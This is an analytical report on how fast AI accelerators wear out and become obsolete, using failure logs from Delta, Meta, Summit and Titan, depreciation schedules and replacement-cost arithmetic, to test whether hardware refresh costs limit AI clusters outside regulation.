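# GPU depreciation and hardware refresh as a recurring cost for AI clusters outside regulation

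## Background: AI clusters, hardware life and the argument about cost

GPU depreciation is the loss of value of AI chips as they age, and a hardware refresh is the purchase of newer chips to replace them. Both are a burden for anyone who owns a large AI data center, because chips make up most of its cost and a faster design comes out every year or two. This matters for regulation because a group that manages to build a large computing site beyond any regulator's reach may still fail to keep it useful if the chips need replacing every few years.

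An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, with thousands of small cores that carry out the same operation at once. This suits neural networks, which spend most of their running time multiplying large tables of numbers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the gain over an ordinary processor at several orders of magnitude. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

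A cluster is many accelerator chips linked by a fast network so that they can work on one task. The most demanding task is training, in which a model learns from data. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it across many chips, which must keep exchanging partial results and sit idle when the links are slow. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that operators therefore tend to put a whole cluster in one place. Running a finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips per copy of the model and can use slower links, and it makes up much of the work for older chips.

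### What lasts decades and what lasts years

The building around a cluster outlives several generations of chips. In its accounts, Alphabet, Google's parent, spreads the cost of its buildings over seven to 40 years and that of its servers and network equipment over about six years. Amazon (2026) uses similar figures. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026) take an engineering view in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*. They needed realistic lifetimes for Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, to spread the emissions from manufacturing over years of use.

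| Part | Alphabet, accounts | Amazon, accounts | Jean Zay, from Léobet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | no depreciation | – | – |
| Buildings | 7 to 40 years | up to 40 years | already over 50 years old |
| Power supply chain | – | – | 25 years |
| Cooling | – | – | 20 years |
| Heavy equipment | – | 10 to 13 years | – |
| Servers, including accelerators | about 6 years | 5 to 6 years | 5 to 6 years of hard use, then about 4 of lighter use |

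The computing hardware in an AI data center is short-lived, and it is also the largest expense. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, estimated the cost of a data center built around Nvidia's GB200 rack, a cabinet holding 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The total was $4.5 million per rack, including $3.0 million, or two thirds, for the rack itself. Electrical systems accounted for 12 percent, cooling 8, the building 5 and land 3. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites a McKinsey projection with a similar split, in which about 60 percent of AI infrastructure spending goes to computing hardware, 25 percent to power and cooling, and 15 percent to construction.

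### Three lifetimes of one chip

People who disagree about how long a chip lasts are often measuring different things. Physical life is how long the chip keeps working. Economic life is how long it is worth more running than switched off or replaced. Accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads the chip's cost in its accounts. The three can differ widely, as they do for Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020 and is now three generations old.

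Accounting life is the period over which a company expenses the price of its hardware. On a six-year schedule, it expenses a sixth of the price each year, so an A100 bought in 2020 has a book value of zero in 2026. The schedule doesn't affect how the hardware runs. Amazon, for example, lengthened the accounting life of its servers from five years to six in January 2024, then cut it back to five for some of them a year later, with no effect on their operation.

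*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts a GPU's physical life at seven to nine years. Google's cloud shut down its last P100s, an older Nvidia chip, in September 2026, nine years after launch by Zeoli's count. Microsoft's cloud dropped the V100, the A100's direct predecessor, eight years after launch. The chips still worked in both cases. These ages are measured from the launch of the design, and many of the individual cards must have been younger. Still, an A100 from the first batches could plausibly run until 2027 or 2029.

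The economic life of GPUs has turned out longer than many expected. In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief of the company, which rents out Nvidia accelerators, disclosed a new A100 contract that extends into 2029. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* noted that this is nine years after the design came out and well past the six-year depreciation schedules of the largest data-center operators. CoreWeave has an incentive to publicize such a deal, and it described the price only as attractive. The contract was also signed during a shortage, and in a glut the same chip might not earn enough to cover its electricity.

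Resale value and frontier training life complicate estimates of how long a GPU lasts. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on building servers from discarded GPUs, found A100s on eBay for about $1,900 in March 2026, 84 percent below the release price. Frontier training life is the time from a chip's release to the last model trained on it that ranked in the top ten by training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found a median of 3.9 years across five designs from the V100 onward, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. An A100 with the median life would have left the frontier around 2024, two years before the end of a six-year depreciation schedule and at least five years before its last paying customer stops using it.

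### Clusters outside regulation

A cluster outside regulation is one that no authority able to enforce AI or export rules effectively supervises. Location, ownership or concealment can each put a cluster in that position, and discussions of the idea turn on a handful of forms:

- **A permissive state** hosts the cluster openly and has no AI rules, or has them and does not apply them.
- **A ship or platform at sea** sits beyond any country's territorial waters. A ship still sails under some state's flag, so this form works only if that state looks away.
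- **Orbit** puts the chips out of an inspector's physical reach, though the country that registers a spacecraft keeps legal jurisdiction over it.
- **A concealed site** stands inside a country that does have rules, and its owners hide it.
- **A sanctioned state** runs or shelters the cluster itself, while foreign suppliers may not lawfully sell to it.

Of these, concealment has drawn the attention of treaty drafters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text with commentary, would let large data centers stay in place under private ownership, with monitoring. It lists as a significant challenge assuring every party that no other is running a secret project on undeclared chips. Sastry and colleagues also list evasion as a limit of regulating AI through its hardware, but they note that thousands of chips drawing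 large amounts of power are hard to hide.

The case is largely hypothetical, because no frontier cluster of any of these kinds is publicly documented. Evidence about the cost of running one comes mostly from lawful clouds, public supercomputing centers and the Chinese grey market, meaning trade in chips outside the channels that their maker or an export authority has approved. Each is an imperfect stand-in. For example, a hidden operator probably cannot call the manufacturer when a server fails, as a cloud company can.

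### The argument

The reasoning that would make hardware turnover a natural brake on such clusters runs as follows.

1. Accelerators lose their usefulness in three to five years.
2. An operator who wants to keep up must therefore buy again at about that interval.
3. Each purchase needs money and a willing seller.
4. Operators outside regulation lack both.
5. So a cluster outside regulation is harder to sustain than to build.

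The claim about three to five years can be tested against failure logs from large fleets, the dates on which operators retire chips, the rental and resale prices of old chips, and lists of which chips trained which models. Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, puts useful life at one to three years. He relies on one unnamed Google architect's estimate for wear, and his case for obsolescence is that Nvidia's GB200 is four to five times as fast at inference as the older H100. Gil Luria of the financial firm D.A. Davidson, in SHINE's *AI's US$400b problem*, warned that chips lose 85 to 90 percent of their market value within three to four years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) reports Nvidia's reply that older chips find buyers for inference and other work. Three to five years fits Epoch AI's frontier training figures quite well, but it already looks too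 short as an estimate of when chips stop working or stop earning money.

Whether an operator has to buy again depends on what the cluster is for. An operator who wants to train rivals to the newest models has to keep up, while one content to run a single existing model for a decade does not. The pressure to upgrade depends on how much more computation a dollar buys with each generation, how fast the largest training runs grow, and how much more better algorithms can do with old chips. *CEO-DC* (2025), a study of when data centers should replace their equipment, lists chip prices of $9,500 for a V100 in 2017, $18,500 for an A100 in 2020, $33,000 for an H100 in 2023 and $44,250 for a B200 in 2024, a rise of roughly 24 percent a year. A newer chip does much more work, so an operator may need fewer of them, but replacing a cluster chip for chip costs more every time.

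The best-supported step in the argument is that purchases need money and a seller. The evidence comes from financing documents and suppliers' own statements. CoreWeave told investors that the costs of a typical five-year contract come at the start, and that it covers them with debt, customer prepayments and other corporate capital. It raised about $18 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its chief executive also said the company had worked for years on its relationships with Nvidia, server makers and memory suppliers to secure parts. New accelerators have few sellers. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main parts of the hardware industry as oligopolies, with chip factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. *DumpsterCluster* puts Nvidia's data-center shipments in 2023 at more than three million GPUs and predicts that each replacement cycle will push millions of old ones onto the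 second-hand market, which, by contrast, has many sellers and little supervision.

The evidence is thinnest on whether operators outside regulation lack money and sellers. Smuggling prosecutions, grey-market prices, sanctions records and state budgets would help answer this, and the answer surely differs between kinds of operator. A rich permissive state may have both, at least until exporting countries object. A sanctioned government may have the money but no lawful seller. A private group hiding a site from its own government is most likely to lack both.

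Even if all four premises hold, sustaining a cluster is harder than building it only if conditions worsen between the first purchase and the next. An operator who lacks money and a seller from the start would also struggle to build the cluster. Conditions could worsen if exporters tighten their controls after the first chips have left, if a backer pays only once, or if the owner buys the chips lawfully and escapes supervision only later. The history of export controls, and of buyers whom suppliers have cut off, may contain examples of such changes.

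### The example cluster

This report compares costs using one example, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators at $40,000 each installed, or $400 million in total. The price per accelerator covers the chip and its share of the server, the rack and the connections inside the rack, but not land, building, power or cooling. It is close to what lawful buyers pay, since the $3.0 million rack that Carpinelli and colleagues priced works out at about $41,700 per GPU.

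Such a cluster would fill about 139 of those racks and hold nearly seven times as many accelerators as the newest part of Jean Zay, which has 1,456 H100s. Lucie 7B, a small open French language model, took 574,564 H100-hours to train on Jean Zay. Ten thousand H100s working without any loss would finish the same job in about two and a half days. The cluster is still modest by industry standards. CoreWeave's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was $9.4 billion, more than twenty times the cluster's price.

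Land, building, power, cooling and other site costs add about $21,000 per accelerator at the US rates that Carpinelli and colleagues give, bringing the first build to roughly $610 million. A refresh at unchanged prices costs $400 million, about a third less than the first build, provided the new chips can use the existing power and cooling. Two refreshes cost $800 million, which is more than the first build. The operator reaches that total after six years if the chips need replacing every three years, or after ten if they last five.

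## How long accelerators physically last, on land, at sea and in orbit

The shortest estimates of an accelerator's life are based on physical wear. Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, says that data centers go through GPUs in one to three years because the chips work constantly, get hot and rarely receive maintenance. If that is right, an operator outside regulation has to replace nearly all its chips by the third year just to maintain its computing capacity, even if it doesn't want faster ones. Failure logs from large clusters suggest a much longer life, but they are easy to misread because interrupted jobs, recoverable errors and cards that need replacing can all appear as GPU failures.

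### What fails in an accelerator

An accelerator card carries a processor, stacks of memory, power circuitry and connectors to the rest of the server. Memory causes a large share of the faults. Each bit is stored as a tiny electric charge, and heat, a cosmic ray or a worn cell can flip the bit. Data-center GPUs store extra check bits, which they use to correct a single flipped bit. When two bits flip in the same word of memory, called a double-bit error, the GPU can detect the error but not correct it, and the job using that data normally crashes.

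Connections can fail too. A badly seated connector can interrupt NVLink, the Nvidia link that GPUs inside a server use to exchange data. A GPU can also lose contact with its host computer, which engineers call falling off the bus. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) attributes this mostly to loose connections, or to contacts that have failed after repeated heating and cooling. The same temperature cycles strain the solder under the chip, because the silicon and the circuit board expand by different amounts. Years of heat and current also wear the parts that regulate the chip's voltage.

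Software causes many apparent hardware failures. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes a period in late 2023 when a driver bug was the main cause of failed jobs on one of Meta's clusters. The failures stopped after engineers fixed the bug, without replacing the GPUs.

### From a failed job to a replaced card

The clearest replacement figures come from Cui and colleagues' study of logs from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. Over 895 days, the A100s had 14,821 critical errors, more than 13 per card per year, and staff replaced four cards, all of which would no longer start. The H100s had 1,821 critical errors in 146 days, and staff replaced two of them, both for memory faults.

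Most of these errors left no lasting damage. When a row of memory goes bad, an A100 or H100 can substitute a spare row at its next reset, and it can do this up to 512 times. It can also stop only the program that touched the bad memory and take that memory out of use. On Delta's H100s, these mechanisms kept the GPU usable after 92 percent of the memory errors that the check bits could not correct. Many other faults cleared after a reset or a reboot, which took two minutes in one incident but 23 hours in another because staff first had to clear the server of other jobs. Even so, the average GPU server was available more than 99 percent of the time.

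Kokolis and colleagues followed 24,000 A100s in two Meta research clusters for 11 months, covering more than 150 million GPU-hours. Among jobs that used more than 128 GPUs, they counted 6.50 failures per thousand server-days on the larger cluster and 2.34 on the smaller. With eight GPUs to a server, the higher figure comes to about 0.3 failures per GPU per year. A failure in this count is not necessarily a dead card, so the figure does not mean that Meta was losing about 30 percent of its A100s every year.

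That conclusion would be wrong because the count includes network links and file systems as well as GPUs, and temporary faults as well as permanent ones. The rate also changes for reasons unrelated to wear. On the larger cluster, it varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 over the year. One spike came from network links on a handful of servers, and the rate tended to rise whenever engineers introduced a new health check, because the check caught previously uncounted faults. Meta did replace GPUs about three times as often on the larger cluster as on the smaller, which is relevant to wear. Kokolis and colleagues think heavier workloads may be the reason, so a rate from a lightly used cluster may be too low for a busy one.

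### Where "one to three years" comes from

The claim that Sayers repeats goes back to one person whom nobody has publicly identified. In *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, written for Tom's Hardware, Shilov reported that a "principal generative AI architect" at Alphabet had allegedly said a GPU lasts one to two years, and three at most, at normal utilization, which Shilov gives as 60 to 70 percent. Shilov added that he could not verify the speaker's identity. Later versions, including Sayers's headline claim in August 2026, omit that caveat. Kshirsagar's figure for wear also rests on this estimate.

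In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the quotation to a post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor. He thinks it came from an interview arranged by Tegus, which pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' technical questions. Such work rewards sounding confident. The speaker also gave an opinion, introduced with "I think", although someone with access to Google's records could have given a failure rate.

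Shilov supported the claim with figures from the training of Llama 3, Meta's large language model. The training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed 148 of those stoppages to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Shilov used these 220 stoppages to calculate an annual failure rate of about 9 percent, or 27 percent over three years.

His arithmetic for one year is right. The run amounted to about 2,420 GPU-years, so 220 events make nine per hundred GPUs per year. But Meta was counting stoppages. All 16,384 GPUs were training one model, so a fault in any of them halted the rest. After a halt, engineers reload the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model, and continue, often with the same GPU after a reset. Zeoli also notes that most GPU memory errors end with a remapped row and a restart. Some of the 220 faults must have ended with a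 new card, so 9 percent is best read as a rough ceiling on the replacement rate in that run. Delta's figures suggest the real rate was far lower.

Frequent stoppages also waste relatively little computing time. The Llama 3 run stopped about once every three hours, but Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that a run of this kind can save a checkpoint in 2.5 seconds every four minutes and lose only about 1 percent of its efficiency.

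Named executives have contradicted the unnamed architect. Zeoli cites Alphabet's head of infrastructure, who said in October 2025 that the company had seven- and eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization. Goedecke cites the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. These statements rule out three years as a maximum lifespan, but neither shows what share of the original chips still work, and both companies have a commercial interest in long-lived chips.

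### Whether old chips fail faster

Delta's A100 record covers less than two and a half years, so it doesn't show what happens later. Engineers usually expect failure rates to follow a bathtub-shaped curve, high at first as manufacturing flaws show up, then flat for a long stretch, then rising as parts wear out. Operators try to get through the first stage before customers use the machines. Google Cloud runs long stress tests on new and repaired machines to find weak units, according to its *Proactive prevention*. On Delta, errors were about ten times as frequent in testing before launch as they were afterwards, and the rate after launch showed no clear trend.

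Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, provides a larger sample of somewhat older chips. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) examined its 27,756 V100s from January 2020 to May 2022. Only 112 of them, or 0.4 percent, had a double-bit error, and the monthly number of these errors stayed about level. Zeoli says this record covers five and a half years, but the logs cover about 2.4. The 0.4 percent figure is not a replacement rate, because cards can fail in other ways and many keep working after a double-bit error. Of the 33 GPUs that had more than one, 11 ended up out of service.

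Heat seems to matter less to memory than Sayers's explanation implies. Oles and colleagues found that high temperatures, even near 90°C, had little effect on Summit's double-bit errors. The errors were more common with sharp swings in power and with heavy use over a chip's lifetime. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) found no strong link between A100 memory errors and temperature, power or utilization.

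The best evidence for short GPU lifetimes comes from Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, which ran 18,688 older Nvidia GPUs from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, interprets a study of Titan as showing that its GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and converts this to a failure rate of 0.3 per year. At that rate, only about 40 percent would have survived three years. Goedecke found from Titan's survival curves that more than 95 percent of the GPUs in the lowest cage of the cabinets were still working after three years. Better cooling in that cage explains part of the difference. The 2.8-year average may also include only the GPUs that failed. Titan also seems to have had a weak batch, since the replacements Oak Ridge installed in 2017 lasted noticeably longer.

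GPU survival on Titan depended heavily on position. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet and warmed as it rose. After six years, survival within the lowest cage ranged from above 90 percent in the bottom positions to a little over 60 percent in the top ones. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a statistical analysis of Titan that also found an effect of position, both on the floor and inside the cabinet. The faults that led to replacement were double-bit errors and GPUs falling off the bus. Losing almost 40 percent in six years is about 8 percent a year, so a loss rate near 9 percent is possible in a badly cooled machine, though the Llama 3 run is not evidence for it. A concealed site that has to hide its heat might have a loss rate closer to that of Titan's upper positions than to Delta's.

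Experience at Jean Zay suggests that well-kept chips can run under heavy use for much longer than three years. Léobet and colleagues report that the center uses its GPUs intensively for five to six years and keeps them busy 85 to 94 percent of that time. This describes how the center uses its machines and does not include how many cards fail during those years.

The table puts the main counts on one scale. The yearly rates are calculated from each source's figures.

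| Fleet | Source | Event | Events per 100 GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 | Cui and colleagues | critical error in the log | about 1,350 |
| Meta, larger research cluster, A100 | Kokolis and colleagues | failure in a large job, from any hardware or system cause | about 30 |
| Meta, smaller research cluster, A100 | Kokolis and colleagues | same | about 11 |
| Llama 3 run, H100 | Shilov | stoppage blamed on a GPU or its memory | 9 |
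| Delta, H100 | Cui and colleagues | replaced card | 0.82 |
| Delta, A100 | Cui and colleagues | replaced card | 0.36 |
| Summit, V100 | Oles and colleagues | GPU with at least one double-bit error | 0.17 |

### Ten thousand chips after five years

If the owner of the example cluster never replaces failed chips, and a fraction *r* of the surviving chips fails each year, then 10,000 × (1 − *r*)^*t* of the original 10,000 chips still work after *t* years.

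| Yearly loss | Basis | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | Delta's A100s | 9,820 | 9,650 |
| 0.82% | Delta's H100s | 9,600 | 9,210 |
| 3% | upper limit for Delta's H100s | 8,590 | 7,370 |
| 9% | Llama 3 stoppages, misread as deaths | 6,240 | 3,890 |

The 0.82 percent rate is based on only two cards. With so few events, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 3 percent a year, which is why the table includes the higher figure. Delta's H100s were also busy only 41 percent of the time on average, and their unusual package joins each GPU closely to an ordinary processor. A cluster that trains models around the clock might wear out faster. If it lost cards three times as fast, which is the ratio of GPU swaps between Meta's two clusters, about 8,800 chips would remain after five years.

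The ten-year column is more speculative because it assumes the rate never rises. Ageing could show first in memory. Delta's H100s had eight row-remapping failures in 146 days, while the A100s had none in 895 days. Cui and colleagues attribute the failures to GPUs running out of spare rows.

An owner could cover losses of this size with spares. At 0.82 percent a year, keeping all 10,000 chips running for five years would take about 410 extra cards, or 4 percent of the original purchase. At 9 percent a year, it would take 4,500. An owner who expects trouble getting parts later could buy the 410 spares at the start. Wear therefore gives the owner of a well-cooled cluster little reason to replace all the chips within five years, so only obsolescence could justify frequent refreshes.

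### Sealed under the sea

All these land-based clusters have technicians on hand. The best-known test of computers without technicians is Microsoft's Project Natick. In 2018 the company sank a sealed steel cylinder, filled with dry nitrogen and holding 864 servers, off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. Nobody could repair anything inside until Microsoft raised it in 2020.

The submerged servers failed about an eighth as often as those on land. Microsoft later reported losing six of 855 servers under water (0.7 percent) and eight of 135 in a comparison group on land (5.9 percent). The counts are small, but chance alone would rarely produce so wide a gap. Microsoft suspected that nitrogen had protected the parts from corrosion by oxygen and moisture, and that having no people around to knock components loose had also helped.

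Natick's servers had no GPUs, however, so they are weak evidence of how long high-bandwidth memory or 700-watt chips would last. The trial was also short compared with the deployments of up to five years that Microsoft envisaged. After each deployment, Microsoft would raise the vessel, replace its computers and sink it again, for at least 20 years in all. It has since ended the project.

Sealed sites have another problem, which the survival table doesn't show. Accelerators usually come eight to a server, and a large training job generally needs complete servers. On land, technicians can replace a dead card with a new one or with a working card from another broken server. Oles and colleagues mention that Summit's staff sometimes moved GPUs between servers to improve reliability. Nobody can replace or move cards inside a sealed vessel. In the worst case, where one dead card idles its seven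 neighbors, a yearly loss of 0.82 percent leaves about 7,200 of 10,000 chips in intact servers after five years. A yearly loss of 9 percent leaves only about 230. Software can often use the seven remaining cards for smaller jobs, so running existing models would suffer less than training new ones.

Natick is a poor guide to a cluster on a ship or platform. Salt air and vibration would wear connectors, and the servers would lack Natick's nitrogen atmosphere unless the owner sealed the computer rooms. But a crew with spares could swap cards much as technicians do on land.

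### In orbit

In space, single particles of radiation can flip bits in a chip or crash it, and the total dose slowly degrades its circuits. Google tested one of its TPUs for both effects in a proton beam as part of Project Suncatcher, a plan for clusters of solar-powered satellites that it announced in November 2025. It expected a shielded chip to absorb about 750 rad, a unit of radiation dose, over a five-year mission. The memory, the most sensitive part, began to behave irregularly at about 2,000 rad. Google saw no permanent failure from accumulated dose up to 15,000 rad, the most it tried on a single chip.

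At 150 rad a year, the memory would take about 13 years to reach the level where the irregularities began. Accumulated dose therefore looks unlikely to end a five-year mission early. However, this was a brief test of very few chips, and a beam on the ground does not reproduce launch stress or years of temperature cycles and mixed radiation. Bit flips from single particles are a separate risk, and a long training run across many satellites would be more exposed to them than a chip answering one short request at a time.

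Planned lifetimes in orbit are still short. Google assumed five years. It intended to launch two prototype satellites with the satellite company Planet by early 2027. Starcloud, a startup that put an H100 into orbit in November 2025, also expects its satellites to last about five years. Its chief executive, Philip Johnston, has tied that figure to the expected life of the Nvidia chips on board.

On land, parts with different lifetimes can wear out separately. When Jean Zay added its H100s in 2024, for example, Léobet and colleagues could reuse their 2020 figures for its power chain and cooling. In a satellite, the chips, the solar panels that power them and the radiators that cool them share one frame that usually nobody can service. The first essential part to fail ends the useful life of the rest. If the chips fail, working panels and radiators go to waste. If the satellite runs out of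 the propellant that holds it in a low orbit, it eventually falls and burns up, even if its chips still work. Robots that could swap a tray of chips in orbit would change this, but neither plan depends on them.

A refresh therefore requires more new equipment in orbit than on the ground. When the owner of the example cluster replaces the chips, it can keep the site, power and cooling, which made up about a third of the cost of the first build. The owner of a satellite cluster has to buy new power and cooling equipment with every new set of chips, and pay to launch all of it.

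## When a working accelerator stops being worth running

Owners switch off many accelerators that still work. Buying and running a newer chip may cost less than running the old one for the same work. Few well-cooled chips wear out within five years, so this cost comparison largely decides how often a cluster needs a refresh.

### The replacement rule

An owner can decide whether to keep a chip in three steps.

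1. Add up what the old chip costs to run for a year, including electricity, cooling, repairs and staff. Leave out its purchase price, because that money is gone either way.
2. Add up the same running costs for a new chip, plus a year's share of its purchase price.
3. Divide each total by the computation the chip does in a year, and compare the results.

The old chip is worth keeping while

R₀ / Q₀ < (K + R₁) / Q₁

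where R₀ and R₁ are the yearly running costs of the old and new chips, Q₀ and Q₁ are the computation each does in a year, and K is the yearly share of the new chip's price. Only the new chip carries a purchase price, which gives the old one a large head start.

Epoch AI prices an H100 at $26,000 in 2025 and estimates that a GB200 delivers 1.76 times as much computation per dollar. Buying an H100's worth of computation in new GB200s therefore costs about $14,800, or $2,950 a year over five years. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* puts the H100's efficiency at up to 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with about 0.8 trillion for an A100, based on Nvidia's specifications. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the B200, from the same Blackwell generation as the GB200, at roughly three times the A100's efficiency.

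The table assumes that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the chips run all year, and that servers, network and cooling bring the total power draw to twice that of the chips alone.

| Yearly cost of one H100's worth of computation | A100, already owned | H100, already owned | GB200, bought new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of purchase price | – | – | $2,950 |
| Electricity | $1,760 | $980 | $590 |
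| Total | $1,760 | $980 | $3,540 |

On these figures, both old chips are worth keeping. Including interest and the price of new servers would widen the gap, while including repair and staff costs would narrow it, especially for the A100, because it takes about three of them to match one H100.

Replacing old A100s with new GB200s saves money only if electricity costs more than about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and replacing H100s saves money only above about 60 cents. A ship or remote site that runs on diesel could plausibly pay more than 20 cents. But if its owner had to pay double for new chips, the A100s would be worth keeping until electricity reached 40 cents. Trouble buying replacements therefore makes existing chips worth running for longer.

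The rule ignores what the old chip would sell for. At the $1,900 that *DumpsterCluster* found on eBay, three A100s would sell for close to $6,000, or about 40 percent of the price of the GB200 capacity that replaces them. That could persuade a lawful owner to sell chips that are still cheap to run. The buyer would presumably keep running them, so the sale wouldn't end their economic life. A concealed operator may not be able to sell without drawing attention.

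### How fast new chips improve

Each improvement in new chips lowers the right-hand side of the inequality. Epoch AI divided the combined computing performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the inflation-adjusted spending on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, this performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years.

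Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. An owner deciding in early 2024 whether to replace a one-year-old H100 had almost nothing better to buy from Nvidia. Two years later, a GB300 offered 2.33 times as much computation per dollar.

Energy efficiency has improved by about 40 percent a year, doubling roughly every two years. If both trends had continued from the GB200's first sales in late 2024, the A100 in the worked example would stop being worth running around the end of 2026, at about six and a half years old. The H100 would reach that point in early 2028, at about five and a half. These ages, counted from the release of the design, are just above the three to five years usually claimed.

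Epoch AI's figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, and the gains on real work can be quite different. Nvidia advertises a cost per token (a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes) up to ten times lower on Blackwell than on the previous generation, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Shows Blackwell Slashing AI Inference Costs By 10X With Open Models*. But newer chips don't always produce tokens more cheaply. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated the full cost of generating text at 100 tokens a second for each user at $0.222 per million tokens on a B200 and $0.276 on the later B300.

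Nvidia now releases a new system roughly every year. The V100 came out in 2017, the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. According to Epoch AI's sales data, the GB200 followed in the last quarter of 2024 and the GB300 in the second quarter of 2025. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that their successor, Vera Rubin, had shipped and that its roadmap was on track. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

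The pace may not hold. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that Nvidia's chief executive did not address rumors that a later rack design, Kyber, had been delayed from 2027 to 2028. Rising costs have also led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year ending in early 2028. Higher prices would make the cost of computation fall more slowly, so older chips would stay worth running for longer even if new designs still appeared every year.

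### When power or floor space is scarce

The worked example assumes that the owner can always buy more electricity. An owner with spare power can keep running the A100s and add new chips beside them. But at a site with a fixed power supply, an old chip uses power that a better chip could use.

Suppose an owner has just enough power to produce one H100's worth of computation on A100s. With the same power, GB200s would produce three H100s' worth. The electricity bill stays the same, so the owner gains two H100s' worth of computation for about $8,900 a year in new chips. Replacing the A100s is worthwhile if an H100's worth of computation brings in more than about $4,430 a year, or 51 cents an hour. If the old chips are H100s, the gain is smaller and the threshold rises to about 84 cents an hour.

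Princeton CITP reported a rental rate of about $2.10 an hour for an H100 in December 2025, which is well above both thresholds and leaves room for idle time, servers and interest. At that rate, an H100 is worth keeping if the site has spare power. Otherwise it is worth replacing, only four years after the design came out. This is probably the strongest case for the three-to-five-year figure outside frontier training, but it holds only for an owner who can get the new chips.

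Much the same reasoning applies to floor space, except that the measure is computation per rack instead of computation per watt. However, new racks draw more power and give off more heat than old ones, so an older hall may need to be rebuilt before it can house them.

The power limit probably constrains concealed clusters most, because drawing more power makes a site easier to find. Their owners have more reason than most to want efficient new chips, but may also have the most trouble buying them. A permissive state with cheap electricity and plenty of land can keep its old chips running.

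In orbit, the power supply is fixed at launch. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives a formula for what this costs. It discounts a satellite's computation for failures, at a yearly rate λ, and for progress in efficiency on the ground, at a yearly rate g. Over a mission of T years, the satellite delivers this fraction of what it would have delivered if its chips neither failed nor fell behind:

(1 − e^(−(λ + g)T)) / ((λ + g)T)

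With failures at 10 percent a year, progress at 20 percent a year and a five-year mission, the fraction is 52 percent. Failures alone would leave 79 percent. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the fraction falls to about 41 percent. The fraction measures competitiveness. Apart from failures, the satellite does as much work in its fifth year as in its first, so an operator who is not competing with anyone on the ground can set g, the rate of progress, to zero.

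### How long chips stay at the training frontier

The best evidence for the three-to-five-year claim is Epoch AI's March 2025 analysis of how long chip designs are used to train frontier models. Epoch AI matched 149 top-ten models to 14 commercial chip designs, and counted a design's frontier training life as ending when the last of its top-ten models was published. It excluded any design used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might still use it to train another.

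| Chip designs | Number | Median frontier training life | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 years |
| Before the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6 to 3.7 years |

Epoch AI gives more weight to the newer group because the V100 marked the start of large industrial training runs. The older designs had each trained only about two frontier models on average, compared with about nine for the newer ones, so the date of an older design's last model is partly luck.

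Five designs are a very small sample. If they were independent draws, the range from the shortest life to the longest would contain the true median about 94 percent of the time, so the typical life could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.5 years. But they are not really independent, because a few large companies make most of the decisions about which chips to train on.

The seven-month rule lowers the median a little, since it removes chips that were still in use and might have gone on to long lives. Using publication dates raises it slightly, because companies often announce a model weeks or months after training ends. Epoch AI could not identify the chips behind 24 of 88 frontier models, although it judged that only nine of these could affect the result.

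A buyer gets less than the full 3.9 years, because they are counted from the design's release. Someone who buys GB200s at the end of 2026 has about two years left at the median. An operator who depends on the grey market may get its chips even later.

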